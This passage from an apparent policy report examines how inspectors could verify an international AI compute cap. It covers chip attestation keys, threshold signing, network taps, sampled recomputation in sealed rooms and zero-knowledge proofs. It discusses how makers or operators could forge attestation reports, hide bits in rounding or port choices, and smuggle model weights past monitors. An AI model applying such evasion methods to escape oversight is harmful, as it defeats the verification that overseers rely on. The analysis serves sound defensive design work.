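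Many business customers, however, pay for a model's answers instead of renting servers. Ansari found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock, two large services of this type, offered attested inference through its programming interface. Their customers can't check which software handles their prompts, although both companies have the underlying technology.

Confidential computing seems to slow a GPU only slightly, by less than 5 percent according to an estimate that Trask and colleagues cite. Size is a bigger obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research workshop in May, says that current products are generally not suitable for large-scale training or for running the biggest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two terabytes of weights would fill 25 H100s, or more than three ordinary eight-chip servers. Each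 chip needs its own attestation, and the links between chips need protection. Hopper chips such as the H100 don't encrypt their fast links to each other, but Blackwell chips can, and Meta is considering them for that reason.

Confidential computing is currently least practical for large training runs, which are the jobs inspectors most need to check because a compute cap mainly concerns them. It is much closer to being useful for inference on small and medium-sized models. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace chips whose security features are inadequate, which would be expensive in a data center with thousands of them.

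People with physical access to the machines have defeated the protections of current products, and under a treaty both the operator and the host state would have that access. The workshop summary concludes that attestations from inside a rival state's data center would probably not be enough on their own, and suggests combining them with outside measurements such as power readings. Cankaya proposes a design that does not require the two sides to trust the same chip.

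## Who holds the attestation keys

Inspectors who rely on a signed report from a chip are trusting whoever controls the signing keys. For chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel, that is the maker, and all three are American companies. The maker also signs the chip's firmware and decides which versions count as safe. Cloud customers can usually accept this, because the maker has little reason to help an operator deceive them. Under a treaty between rival countries, one side would have to rely on a company that the other side's government can give orders to.

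### From the fused secret to the root certificate

The owner of a private key uses it to make digital signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. Whoever issues a certificate needs one too, so certificates form a chain that ends at a root certificate, which its owner signed. Nobody can check the root against a higher certificate, so inspectors have to decide whether to trust it.

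*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) works out how this chain fits together on Nvidia's H100, using patents, talks, the open-source part of the driver and its own experiments. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a secret identity key into the chip's fuses, and nobody can change it afterwards. Each time the chip starts, permanent code inside it checks the first piece of replaceable firmware and measures some of the chip's security settings. The chip uses these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. It uses the fused key to certify that the attestation key is its own.

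AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) describes a shorter chain. Intel's chain, like Nvidia's, has a separate key for signing reports (Intel 2024).

| Maker | Key that signs the report | What vouches for that key | Top of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (H100) | Attestation key, derived when the chip starts | The fused identity key, which two intermediate certificates link to the root | Nvidia's root certificate |
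| AMD | A key unique to one chip and one set of firmware versions | AMD's intermediate key for the product line | AMD's root key for the product line |
| Intel | Attestation key | The server's provisioning certification key, which Intel certifies | Intel |

Ideally, a chip's secret would exist only inside the chip, but AMD presumably keeps a copy, and Intel says it does so for servers with several processors. AMD lets customers request certificates for firmware it has not released yet, so that they can upgrade without delay. No customer's chip has run that firmware, so AMD must be able to work out the future public key without the chip. Intel's registration service stores the multiprocessor servers' root keys and later derives the public halves of their certification keys from them. Anyone who stole the stored secrets, or obtained them by court order, could probably derive the private halves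 as well.

Someone could also create an identity for a chip that doesn't exist, in any of several places. For its network switches, Nvidia keeps one intermediate signing authority at its headquarters and others for each manufacturing facility.

### Firmware, accepted versions and revocation

The certificates show which chip signed a report, but inspectors also need to trust the firmware that measured the software. An Nvidia GPU starts its main firmware only after checking Nvidia's signature on it. Nvidia may have signed a version before anyone discovered a flaw in it, so whoever checks the report compares its measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces, signs and publishes for each version of its drivers and firmware.

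The checker also queries another Nvidia service to see whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain. Revocation can apply to software as well as chips. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver is no longer usable and that users must switch to another version. AMD publishes lists of revoked certificates, and Intel supplies such lists along with certificates and firmware version information.

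Customers can do the comparison themselves or send the chip's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed verdict. Nvidia says the service collects internet addresses and each GPU's unique identity, and deletes them when it no longer needs them. If inspectors used it every day, the company would build a partial inventory of another country's data centers. Nvidia also announced that its attestation services would require an account and an access key from August 15, 2025, so it could refuse to serve inspectors.

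A second company's checking service may not check all the evidence itself. Intel offers a combined check of its processors and Nvidia's GPUs, but it forwards the GPU evidence to Nvidia and passes on Nvidia's answer.

| Point of control | Who has it for Nvidia chips | How the holder could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identities | Nvidia's root, intermediate and factory authorities | Certify a fake chip |
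| Firmware signing | Nvidia | Sign firmware that copies customers' data or misreports what the chip runs |
| Accepted versions | Nvidia's reference-value service | List harmful firmware as normal, or leave out an honest version |
| Revocation | Nvidia's certificate-status service | Declare honest chips or drivers invalid |
| Checking | Nvidia's attestation service, if inspectors use it | Give a false verdict, refuse service or record who owns which chips |

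### Forged reports, false alarms and spying firmware

Anyone who has a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce a valid attestation report for any software without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Inspectors could make one kind of forgery harder by recording each chip's public key when the operator installs it. They could then reject reports from chips they hadn't recorded, and they would notice if a recorded chip had a new key. With AMD processors, they would have to record the key again after firmware updates, because it changes with the firmware version. Recording public keys wouldn't help if the maker had kept a copy of the chip's secret, since a report signed with that copy would look exactly like a real one.

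A forged report also has to fit the other evidence. If Nvidia signed false reports that 100 chips were running ordinary inference while they were training a model, inspectors' power sensors could still detect the training. The forger would need help from the operator, and perhaps from whoever guards the sensors.

Chips can fail attestation even when nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia repairs faulty memory on some GPUs by permanently switching off the affected channels, which changes the measurements in the chip's report. Nvidia warned that attestation could fail on these chips because older drivers didn't recognize the repair, although the chips were working normally. Inspectors under a treaty who saw such failures would have to ask the maker whether they had an innocent cause, and a maker acting in bad faith could give a false answer.

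Spying firmware would be harder to notice, because if Nvidia signed an update that copied customers' prompts and published its measurements as normal, every attestation would pass. Outsiders would have to find the problem in the firmware itself, most of which is closed. Gu and colleagues could modify only the driver module that runs on the server's main processor. They could not establish which of the GPU's internal processors produces the attestation report, because Nvidia's patents conflict with a company presentation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

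### American keys in China, Chinese keys in America

A government could order a company under its jurisdiction to do any of these things, perhaps in secret. Cankaya thinks rival states are unlikely to trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own.

The problem depends on where the chips are. If Chinese inspectors check a data center in Texas full of Nvidia chips, the host country also has power over the chipmaker. The US government could order Nvidia to sign false reports that the chips were running permitted inference when they were training a prohibited model, so China would have little reason to trust the reports.

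If American inspectors check Nvidia chips in Shanghai, they have better reason to trust the keys, though they would still worry about someone in the building tampering with the chips. China, as the host, has more to fear in this case. Washington could have Nvidia revoke the chips' keys during a dispute, learn from the checking service which chips were in use, or approve firmware that copied Chinese companies' data. Beijing would find these risks plausible because the US government already uses export licenses to decide which Chinese customers may have advanced chips.

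China could avoid those risks by using Huawei's AI chips. But if Huawei controls their root keys as Nvidia does for its own chips, American inspectors in Shanghai would face the same problem as the Chinese inspectors in Texas, because Beijing could order Huawei to sign anything. A third country that rented out Huawei chips would have to worry about Beijing revoking them.

### Other possible key holders

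Treaty drafters could give the keys to someone other than the maker.

| Who holds the signing keys | Who could forge a clean report | Who could invalidate honest chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The maker, or its government | The maker, or its government | The maker belongs to one side |
| Host state | The state under inspection | The host state, at its own expense | Inspectors gain almost no evidence |
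| Inspectorate | The inspectorate | The inspectorate | A rival state could disrupt the data center or approve spying firmware |
| Separate root for each party | Each party could forge only reports that its own root vouches for | Each party, but only for its own checks | Everyone still relies on the same hardware |
| Joint signing | Any group large enough to sign | Any group large enough to sign a revocation | Allies may act together, and refusals can delay repairs |

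The table covers only the signing keys. Under every arrangement, a maker that kept copies of the chips' own secrets could still use them to sign false reports.

Giving each party its own root has a commercial precedent. BlueField-3, an Nvidia processor that handles network traffic, stores Nvidia's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers install their own chains in others, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. But Nvidia does not support other parties' attestation certificates on another line of security components. With separate roots, the United States and China could each examine and certify the same chip without relying on the other's certificate. Both would still depend on one company's design for the chip, including the circuit that makes the signatures.

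AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) offers much less independence. It lets a cloud company use a key that belongs to the company instead of to each chip, but AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) shows that the key's certificate still chains to AMD's root. The certificate identifies only the cloud company, so it doesn't reveal which machine a customer is using. Inspectors who wanted to count chips would need another way to tell them apart.

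### The arithmetic of joint signing

With joint signing, a certificate, firmware update or revocation takes effect only if at least t of the n key holders sign it. Any t holders who can approve something true can also approve something false. To block a signature, enough holders have to refuse that fewer than t are left:

holders needed to approve or forge = t

holders needed to block = n − t + 1

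The two numbers always add up to n + 1. A higher threshold therefore makes forgery harder and obstruction easier.

| | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Holders needed to approve or forge | 3 | 4 |
| Holders needed to block | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that thieves get enough keys to forge, if each key has a 10 percent chance of theft | 0.9 percent | 0.05 percent |
| Chance that too few holders can sign, if each has a 10 percent chance of being unavailable | 0.9 percent | 8.1 percent |

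The percentages assume that each theft or absence is independent of the others, which may not hold for allied governments. Suppose the holders are the United States, China and three other countries. Under 3 of 5, the United States needs the support of two of the other three countries to get firmware approved over China's opposition. Under 4 of 5 it needs all three, and could still get them if they are American allies.

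Neither arrangement gives China or the United States a veto. Requiring all five signatures would give both a veto, but losing a single key would then block every update. Drafters could instead require signatures from both rivals and one of the other three key holders. Neither rival could then forge anything without the other, although each could block an update on its own.

A veto is dangerous when an update fixes a security flaw. If an update needs four of five signatures, two governments exploiting the flaw could keep it open by refusing to sign. The parties might therefore require fewer signatures for an urgent repair, once they have checked that it changes nothing else.

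Wrongly revoking chips does far more damage if they shut down without approval than if they keep working and inspectors merely stop accepting their reports. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with mechanisms that also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They also describe a licensing system in which a few of the host's own chips would authorize the others to run. The inspectorate would see each authorization but could not refuse it.

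None of the five governments necessarily represents the customers. All five might agree to firmware that lets them read a drug company's data. Giving a key to a body that represents customers would help only if the rules required its signature.

### Moving firmware approval to an inspectorate

Existing chips accept only firmware signed by their maker. A new signing body would need either new chips or a share of the maker's key, and a maker such as Nvidia could not easily prove that it hadn't kept a complete copy of the key.

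With today's chips, an inspectorate could take the more modest step of keeping its own list of accepted measurements. Nvidia would continue to sign the firmware, but inspectors would reject reports from any version not on their list. They would examine each version before adding it, and the host state would want to examine it too. Baker and colleagues suggest that rivals produce the accepted measurements together by simulating a permitted start-up in a protected environment.

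This would limit the maker's ability to secretly add harmful firmware, although the inspectorate would still need a way to withdraw a version quickly. It would not cover the permanent code that runs first, because no earlier code on the chip can measure it. Inspectors would have to examine the chip physically to check that code.

### Open designs, physical keys and microscopes

OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for roots of trust, the small parts of a chip or server that protect keys and check firmware. Anyone can check the designs for mistakes or hidden functions. Gloria Z cites them, along with the company Tropic Square's work, as evidence that auditable hardware is making progress, and notes that some of these designs are already in products such as Chromebooks.

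An open design doesn't prove that the factory built the chip to match it. Baker and colleagues point out that a chip could contain an open root of trust as a decoy while another circuit actually performed that role. Even with an open design, someone has to create and certify the keys.

Keys derived from physical variation could remove part of that last problem. Manufacturing leaves tiny random differences in each chip's circuits. A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns these differences into a secret that the chip can regenerate when needed, so the maker doesn't have to write one into the fuses. Gloria Z sees this as a possible way to avoid trusting the maker to create the keys. The parties would still need to record which public key belongs to which chip, preferably with everyone present, and make sure the circuit doesn't leak the secret. Cankaya accepts PUFs as one layer of defense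 but would not rely on them alone.

Inspectors could take chips apart to find out what a factory made. Baker and colleagues describe removing the layers one at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and reconstructing the circuit. Inspectors would compare the result with the declared design, and they would also have to check that design for backdoors. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but laboratories could work faster by imaging each layer on a separate copy of the chip.

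If a backdoor is part of the design, every copy has it, and inspectors could find it by examining one chip thoroughly. If someone altered only 1 percent of the chips, inspectors would need to destroy about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 300 would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. Scanning only the security circuits would save time, but Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia's GPUs have no separate module used only for security.

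Researchers disagree about which malicious chip changes inspectors could detect with a microscope. Cankaya cites an experiment that hid a malicious change by altering the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, without adding circuits. Cankaya considers such changes almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Baker and colleagues cite other work suggesting that careful examination of selected layers may reveal even malicious analog circuits. An inspectorate would need to know which view is right for the chip it was checking.

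### Should rivals stop looking for a chip they both trust?

Cankaya wants researchers to give much lower priority to AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya wants them instead to combine devices that each side trusts separately and have the devices check each other's results.

Part of the argument is that a secure processor isn't enough. To read data from an optical cable, for example, a monitoring device needs another complex chip that turns light into bits. Securing the supply of such components takes years and expensive facilities even when only one country's security agencies have to trust them, but Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months.

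Cankaya also points to nuclear arms control. An inspector may need to confirm that an object is a real warhead without learning its design, so researchers have tried to build electronic systems that measure the object and show only the answer. The host has to be sure the equipment leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure it isn't rigged. According to Cankaya, three decades of such work produced no mutually trusted system more complex than extremely minimal chips. AI chips are vastly more complicated. A review that Cankaya quotes found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

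Gloria Z is more hopeful about shared hardware because there is commercial demand for confidential computing. Companies that sell private AI services have to persuade customers that the hardware is secure, and their spending could also improve the tools inspectors need. Shared security technology often becomes open over time, as operating systems and encryption methods have. Gloria Z therefore thinks most of the current flaws can be fixed. She concedes, however, that companies gain little from defending against a hostile state, and that there is no agreed solution to the problem of the maker controlling the keys.

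Baker and colleagues are less optimistic about current chips but don't rule them out. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technology. Replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion at their assumed price. Yet features inside the chip offer the most direct view of its work, while external devices provide only indirect evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest states could start with other methods and add better chips later.

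Cankaya has the stronger case for a treaty in the next few years, because chip makers created the keys in the chips already in data centers, and open design will not change that. Attestation could still help a national regulator that trusts the maker, or protect customers from an operator. Inspectors for a treaty between rivals would need evidence that remained convincing even if the maker had falsified every signed report.

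## Checking sampled records inside the data center

Inspectors don't have to trust what a chip reports if they can record the data passing through the cables around it and recheck a random part later. Cankaya's 2026 draft has the most complete design for this. The operator stores the records, and the inspectorate holds only cryptographic commitments to them. The inspectorate later picks some records to open in a sealed room on the operator's site, where computers repeat the work and output a short verdict. The inspectorate's machines would therefore read some customers' data, although its staff normally would not. Nobody has built the whole system yet.

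### From saved weights to network taps

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed that developers could prove they had trained a model by having a checker repeat samples of the work. The developer saves copies of the weights during training and records which data it used between copies. The checker reruns a few of these intervals and compares the results with the saved weights. The results rarely match exactly, so the checker has to accept small differences. Zhang and colleagues (2022) exploited that tolerance to forge acceptable records with less computation than honest training requires.

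*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapted the method to international agreements. Chips would regularly log fingerprints of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would collect the logs from a sample of chips. The owner would then have to produce a training record that explained each fingerprint. This works only if the chips log accurately, so it has the same main weakness as attestation. Cankaya's design records on the cable instead of in the chip. Most of the recent tests of recomputation also deal with inference, which is easier to repeat than training.

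### Taps, split fiber and one-way links

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. Taps are common in finance. The German stock exchange, for example, used 60 tapping devices in Frankfurt to keep timed records of trading traffic. Cankaya proposes placing taps on every cable between a group of AI servers and the outside world.

The tap turns each group of data packets into a 256-bit fingerprint, which serves as the commitment. Nobody knows how to make two records with the same fingerprint, so the operator can't swap in a more innocent-looking record later. Inspectors can't work backward from a fingerprint to the data, but they could guess the data and check whether its fingerprint matches, as they could with scrambled company names.

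Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, show that an inspectorate could easily guess some AI answers from their fingerprints. AI services often send an answer one token at a time. If each token travels in its own packet with its own fingerprint, and the rest of the packet is predictable, the inspectorate could calculate the fingerprint for each of the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. The paper recommends putting at least ten tokens in each packet or calculating one fingerprint for every 100 packets.

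The inspectorate has to trust the tap, so the operator needs to know that it sends out only fingerprints. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends. The operator then calculates the same fingerprints from its own records and compares them. In the simplest kind of splitter, two glass fibers are fused together so that some of the light from one enters the other. A splitter contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

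A malicious tap could still hide a message in the timing or color of its light pulses. To prevent this, a device belonging to the operator converts the light into an electrical signal and retransmits it as new light on the device's own schedule. A second splitter then lets the inspectorate check that the operator hasn't altered the fingerprints.

Customer traffic needs similar cleaning, because the operator could use it to smuggle out the results of hidden work. For example, a computer can send one secret bit by choosing port 5000 or 5001 when it opens a connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that comes to about 10 megabytes a day. A device called an active warden overwrites such choices with random numbers. If either side picked these numbers alone, it could hide messages in them. Instead, each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result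 is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

The inspectorate's questions enter the sealed room through a one-way link that has a laser only at the sending end and a light detector only at the receiving end.

### One request, from the tap to the verdict

When the hospital from the earlier example sends a patient note to be summarized, the note arrives encrypted, and the operator's gateway decrypts it. The tap fingerprints the note on its way to the servers and the summary on its way out, without identifying the content of either.

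Both the operator and the inspectorate receive the fingerprints. The operator keeps the note and the summary, and lists them in an index that shows which job each range of fingerprints belongs to. The operator can give the inspectorate a version of the index with only general labels, such as "answer to a prompt".

Later, the inspectorate picks a random set of fingerprints that includes this one. The operator must supply the note, the summary, the model and the settings used. All of this goes into the sealed room, which contains three small computer clusters. The operator trusts one, the inspectorate trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Splitters give all three clusters the same data.

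Each cluster first checks that the data match the fingerprint, then runs the model on the note again and compares the new summary with the old one. Rerunning the model takes more computing power than a simple, secure computer has, so Cankaya would let that computer hand the work to an ordinary AI chip without revealing the expected answer, which a compromised chip could otherwise just copy. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* gives this job to another tap, which forwards only the inputs to the chip and compares the chip's output with the operator's claim.

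Finally, the clusters apply the rule. Under a compute cap, they might only need to confirm that the job was inference, as the operator declared. If their verdicts match, the result leaves the room through splitters, so both sides can see it.

| Stage | What the inspectorate learns |
|---|---|
| The tap fingerprints the traffic | How many fingerprints there are and when they arrive, which gives a rough idea of how busy the site is |
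| The operator stores and indexes the record | Nothing, or a general label |
| The inspectorate picks a sample | Only which fingerprints it has picked |
| The operator opens the record in the room | Nothing, unless the record is missing or doesn't match its fingerprint |
| The clusters repeat the job and compare verdicts | Nothing, unless they disagree |
| The verdict leaves | That the sampled records passed, or the fingerprints of those that did not |

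A deliberate fault could leak more. If the inspectorate had secretly programmed its cluster to give a wrong verdict whenever a record mentioned a certain drug, the three clusters would disagree on that record and no verdict would leave. The inspectorate would learn from the missing verdict that the drug had come up, which is one bit of information. Cankaya suggests that the parties agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate before investigating.

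The leak can exceed one bit if the room reports on many records separately. With 1,000 records and one tolerated fault, the inspectorate's cluster could spoil any one of the checks, and which one it spoils can carry about ten bits. Releasing a single verdict for the whole batch would bring the leak back to one bit.

The inspectorate's cluster handles model weights and patient notes, so a leak of even a few bits could matter. The room therefore needs stricter protection against hidden radio or power-line signals than the rest of the data center. It might hold only three racks of equipment, which would make it easier to protect. Cankaya would replace the room with cryptographic proofs if they become practical.

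### How many records inspectors have to open

If a share p of the records is prohibited and inspectors open n random ones, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 1 record in 10,000 is prohibited. Inspectors who open 30,000 records then have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one prohibited record, provided that the check detects every prohibited record in the sample. At a site with a billion records, 100,000 would be prohibited, and inspectors would open about one record in 33,000.

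| Prohibited share | Records to open for a 95 percent chance | Share of a billion records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 0.0003% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 0.3% |

The number of records inspectors need to open hardly depends on how many the site handles, so sampling exposes the smallest share of records at the largest sites. Repeated sampling still exposes more records over time. Suppose the medical software firm sends 1,000 notes a day to a site that handles a billion records a day, and inspectors open 30,000 of them daily. Each day's sample would have about a 3 percent chance of including one of the firm's notes. Over a year, about 11 of its notes would end up in the sealed room.

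The number of records opened could be higher, because the inspectorate picks fingerprints, and one fingerprint may cover several customers' data. Cankaya and colleagues describe a fingerprint that covers 150 packets. The first 120 carry the whole answer to one prompt, and the other 30 carry part of the answer to a second, so the operator has to open both records. Packets from many customers mix on a busy cable, so 150 packets could come from as many as 150 requests. In that extreme case, 30,000 picks would open 4.5 million records. The tap could avoid this by grouping packets by connection. Otherwise, larger groups would make customers' data harder to guess but expose more customers each time the inspectorate picked a sample.

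To check a compute cap, inspectors should pick records in proportion to the chip-hours each one used. A prohibited training run might be a single record among a billion chat requests, and 30,000 picks that gave every record the same chance would almost certainly miss it. At the 10,000-chip data center in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁴ operations uses about 0.8 percent of a year's capacity, so about 380 picks weighted by chip-hours over the year would give a 95 percent chance of finding it. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 3,800.

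These numbers are encouraging for customers, because inspectors would open far fewer records than they would to enforce a ban on rare uses. But the method catches only runs that the operator has declared as something else. If the operator says that some chips were idle, those chips have no job record to sample, and inspectors would need power sensors or another way to account for them.

### When the same job gives a different answer

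Recomputation works best if the second run gives exactly the same result as the first. The results can differ because AI chips round numbers as they go, so the order of additions matters. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would round 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would round 1,000 + 8 to 1,010. A chip may change the order depending on how many requests it processes together, and a tiny difference can lead the model to choose another word.

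If the sealed room tolerates such differences, the operator can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues use tests by Rinberg and colleagues to estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could leak this way even when inspectors check answers by recomputation. At that rate, 200,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough for an operator with full control of the outputs to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

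The remedy is to record everything that affects the rounding. Cankaya lists the chip type, the exact weights, how the operator divides the model among chips, the software versions and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size normally changes while an inference service is running. Cankaya has written software that reproduces a chip's exact rounding for a small language model, though it is not yet efficient. DeepSeek has also released software that makes inference on its models repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed.

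Exact recomputation is plausible for a company that runs a few standard models. But customers who rent chips choose their own software, and one component that adds numbers in an unpredictable order is enough to prevent an exact match. If inspectors required repeatable software, they would be dictating how thousands of customers write their programs.

### Rechecking training

Training, the activity a compute cap limits, is harder to check. A patient note and its summary take up a few kilobytes, but repeating one step of training in the room requires all the model's weights from just before that step, plus other numbers the training program keeps for each weight. For a model the size of Covenant 72B, these usually total about a terabyte.

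No operator would save that much after every step. It could save occasional copies, as in proof-of-learning, and inspectors could use the room to rerun the interval between two of them. If Covenant 72B's developers had saved 1,000 copies, each interval would contain about 4.8 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip of the kind used in the earlier examples would need about 330 hours to repeat one. The same chip could process 30,000 chat requests of 10,000 tokens each, on a model with 70 billion weights, in about 29 hours. Inspectors could rerun some training intervals, but they would have to choose them carefully.

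Taps also work less well for training, because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* describes two options. Inspectors could record only the traffic entering and leaving the whole cluster that a training run uses, or they could tap the fast internal links and record random portions of the traffic. According to the paper, a tap on the links between racks misses whatever the chips inside one rack send each other. It is also unclear whether passive splitters work reliably at the speeds of these links.

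Cankaya and colleagues chose the outer boundary and designed their device for companies that sell answers from language models. They acknowledge that the device doesn't directly stop hidden computation and only makes it hard to get the results out. An operator might train a prohibited model inside the boundary and use it there.

### The operator's archive and encrypted traffic

The biggest change for customers might be that the operator has to keep every prompt and answer for as long as the inspectorate may ask for them, including the 99.997 percent that nobody ever opens. This conflicts with zero-data-retention contracts, and it would create a store of patient notes that hackers could target.

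A short deadline for picking samples would help protect customers' data. If the inspectorate had to choose within seven days, the operator could then delete everything else. Cankaya, however, sees an advantage in letting inspectors recheck old records with better software, since a cheater can't know what future programs will detect. The longer the records are kept, the more customers also have to worry that someone will reprogram the screening for another purpose.

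The tap in the hospital example receives readable data because it sits behind the operator's gateway. If the data stay encrypted all the way to the servers, the tap can fingerprint only the encrypted version. Cankaya and colleagues propose that the operator then store the keys and supply them when the inspectorate picks a record.

But an operator that rents out confidential virtual machines has neither the keys nor the readable data. Its customers would have to keep both and produce them on request, perhaps months later. If a customer lost its keys or went out of business, the operator would fail the check through no fault of its own. The parties could make each customer responsible for its own records, but inspectors would then need some way to penalize customers who claimed to have lost records they wanted to hide.

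### What it would cost

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a site with 100,000 chips would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of answers a year, with another 200 petabytes of fingerprints for the inspectorate to keep. Hard drives for the answers would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. Most of the volume is formatting data around individual tokens, so a more compact format could reduce it by a factor of 100 or more. With a seven-day deadline, even the original format would need only about 24 petabytes of storage at any time.

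The estimate covers one copy of the data on bare drives and assumes that the traffic consists of requests to language models, but tenants of a commercial cloud also move videos, datasets and backups. The cost of the taps depends on the actual mix of traffic at AI data centers, which Cankaya lists as an open question. The goal is to keep the whole system below 10 percent of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1 percent. Guards, enclosures and regular examinations of the equipment may cost more than the electronics.

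### Who is to blame for a failed check

A check can fail in three ways. If the operator can't produce a record that matches the fingerprint, the operator has failed outright. If the record matches but the repeated job gives a different result, the operator may have lied about the job, recorded the wrong settings or had a faulty chip. If the clusters in the room give different results from each other, the inspectorate's own equipment may be faulty.

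Cankaya argues that a system doesn't have to catch every violation, because cheating states want to avoid exposure. One failed check could be enough to expose a cheater, but only if a failure is good evidence of cheating. Suppose inspectors open 30,000 records a day, and hardware faults and software errors cause 1 honest record in 10,000 to fail. An honest operator would average three failures a day. So would a cheater with perfectly reliable systems and 1 prohibited record in 10,000. A cheater could therefore keep its violations near the normal failure rate and blame them on faulty chips.

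Honest failures therefore have to be much rarer than the violations inspectors are looking for. At a rate of 1 in a million, the same sample would produce about 11 honest failures a year, few enough for people to investigate each one. The parties would need to measure the normal rate before the treaty took effect, preferably on hardware that both sides had watched.

Inspectors could learn more from the pattern of failures. A chip error should usually spoil one job, while a wrong software version would affect every job that used it. If failures recurred on the same group of chips, inspectors would have good reason to look at those chips. The step-by-step disclosure that Cankaya proposes should therefore start with records from the same chips or software, before anyone asks to read what a customer wrote.

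A compute cap can be checked more reliably than a ban on particular uses, because an AI system judging what conversations mean would make mistakes even if recomputation worked perfectly.

### Prototypes

So far, researchers have tested only parts of the system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their tap design in software, and the simulation handled about 39 megabits a second. A typical cable at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. Other researchers have used programmable network switches to build active wardens that work at such speeds, but Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which nobody has made. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months.

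Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Its announcement also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification tools on H100 servers and publishes the results, including failures.

Amodo has published measurements for a supporting method, in which inspectors make a machine erase its memory and prove that it has done so. Erasing the memory could disrupt hidden training that stays inside the taps' boundary. The machine fills its memory with numbers calculated from a key that the inspectors supply. The inspectors then ask for the numbers at random locations and allow too little time to recalculate them, so the machine can answer only if it has stored them.

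In Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes*, engineers erased more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, and measured the method's speed on a server with Nvidia H200 chips. From these tests they estimated that wiping a tray of the newer GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, or more than 24 hours if its disks were wiped too. This method is therefore too slow for the earlier proposal to wipe machines every few minutes. Amodo suggests keeping the disks outside the trays, which would avoid the longest delay.

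*Fides*, an open-source project, simulates the sampling step in software. In its demonstration, a device hides one training step in each batch of inference. The checks have about a 46 percent chance of catching the device in any one batch and more than 99.7 percent within ten batches. The simulation uses invented activity records instead of real chip traffic, so it tests the arithmetic and the cryptography but not the taps. The project's documentation relays a progress report in which Amodo rated most of the engineering tasks for this approach as not started or not on track.

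At the research workshop in May 2026, Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that handles non-repeatable inference. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026*, describes many of the approaches discussed there as not yet ready for use at scale. Nobody has tried taps, an archive and a sealed room together in a working commercial data center where tenants run their own software.

### A room in every building or one shared site

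Cankaya prefers a sealed room in every data center because customers' data would then never leave the building, even in encrypted form. But each room adds a place where the inspectorate's equipment handles secrets, and a country with 50 large data centers would have to guard 50 rooms. Operators could instead send encrypted records to a few shared rooms.

The jointly checked data center that Harack and colleagues suggest could house a shared room or run the most sensitive training itself. Both sides could watch the construction and inspect the equipment before any customer's data arrived, which is much easier than searching a building already full of machines. They would still have to decide whose chips to install, and building a joint site would take longer than adding taps to existing data centers.

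For ordinary tenants, the room in the data center seems better, because their records would stay under the same national law and the same operator. A shared site makes more sense for the few training runs large enough to approach the cap. Their developers could plan for inspection from the start, and neither side would have to send its equipment into a building that holds other people's data.

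## Proving facts about a computation without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A customer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing the inspector the weights, the prompt or the answer. The inspector would not have to trust a chip maker's keys or send equipment into a sealed room. Researchers can now make such proofs for large language models, but making one takes roughly 40 to 95 times as much computation as running the model. Proofs of training still cover only small models or small additions to larger ones.

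### How a proof can hide its subject

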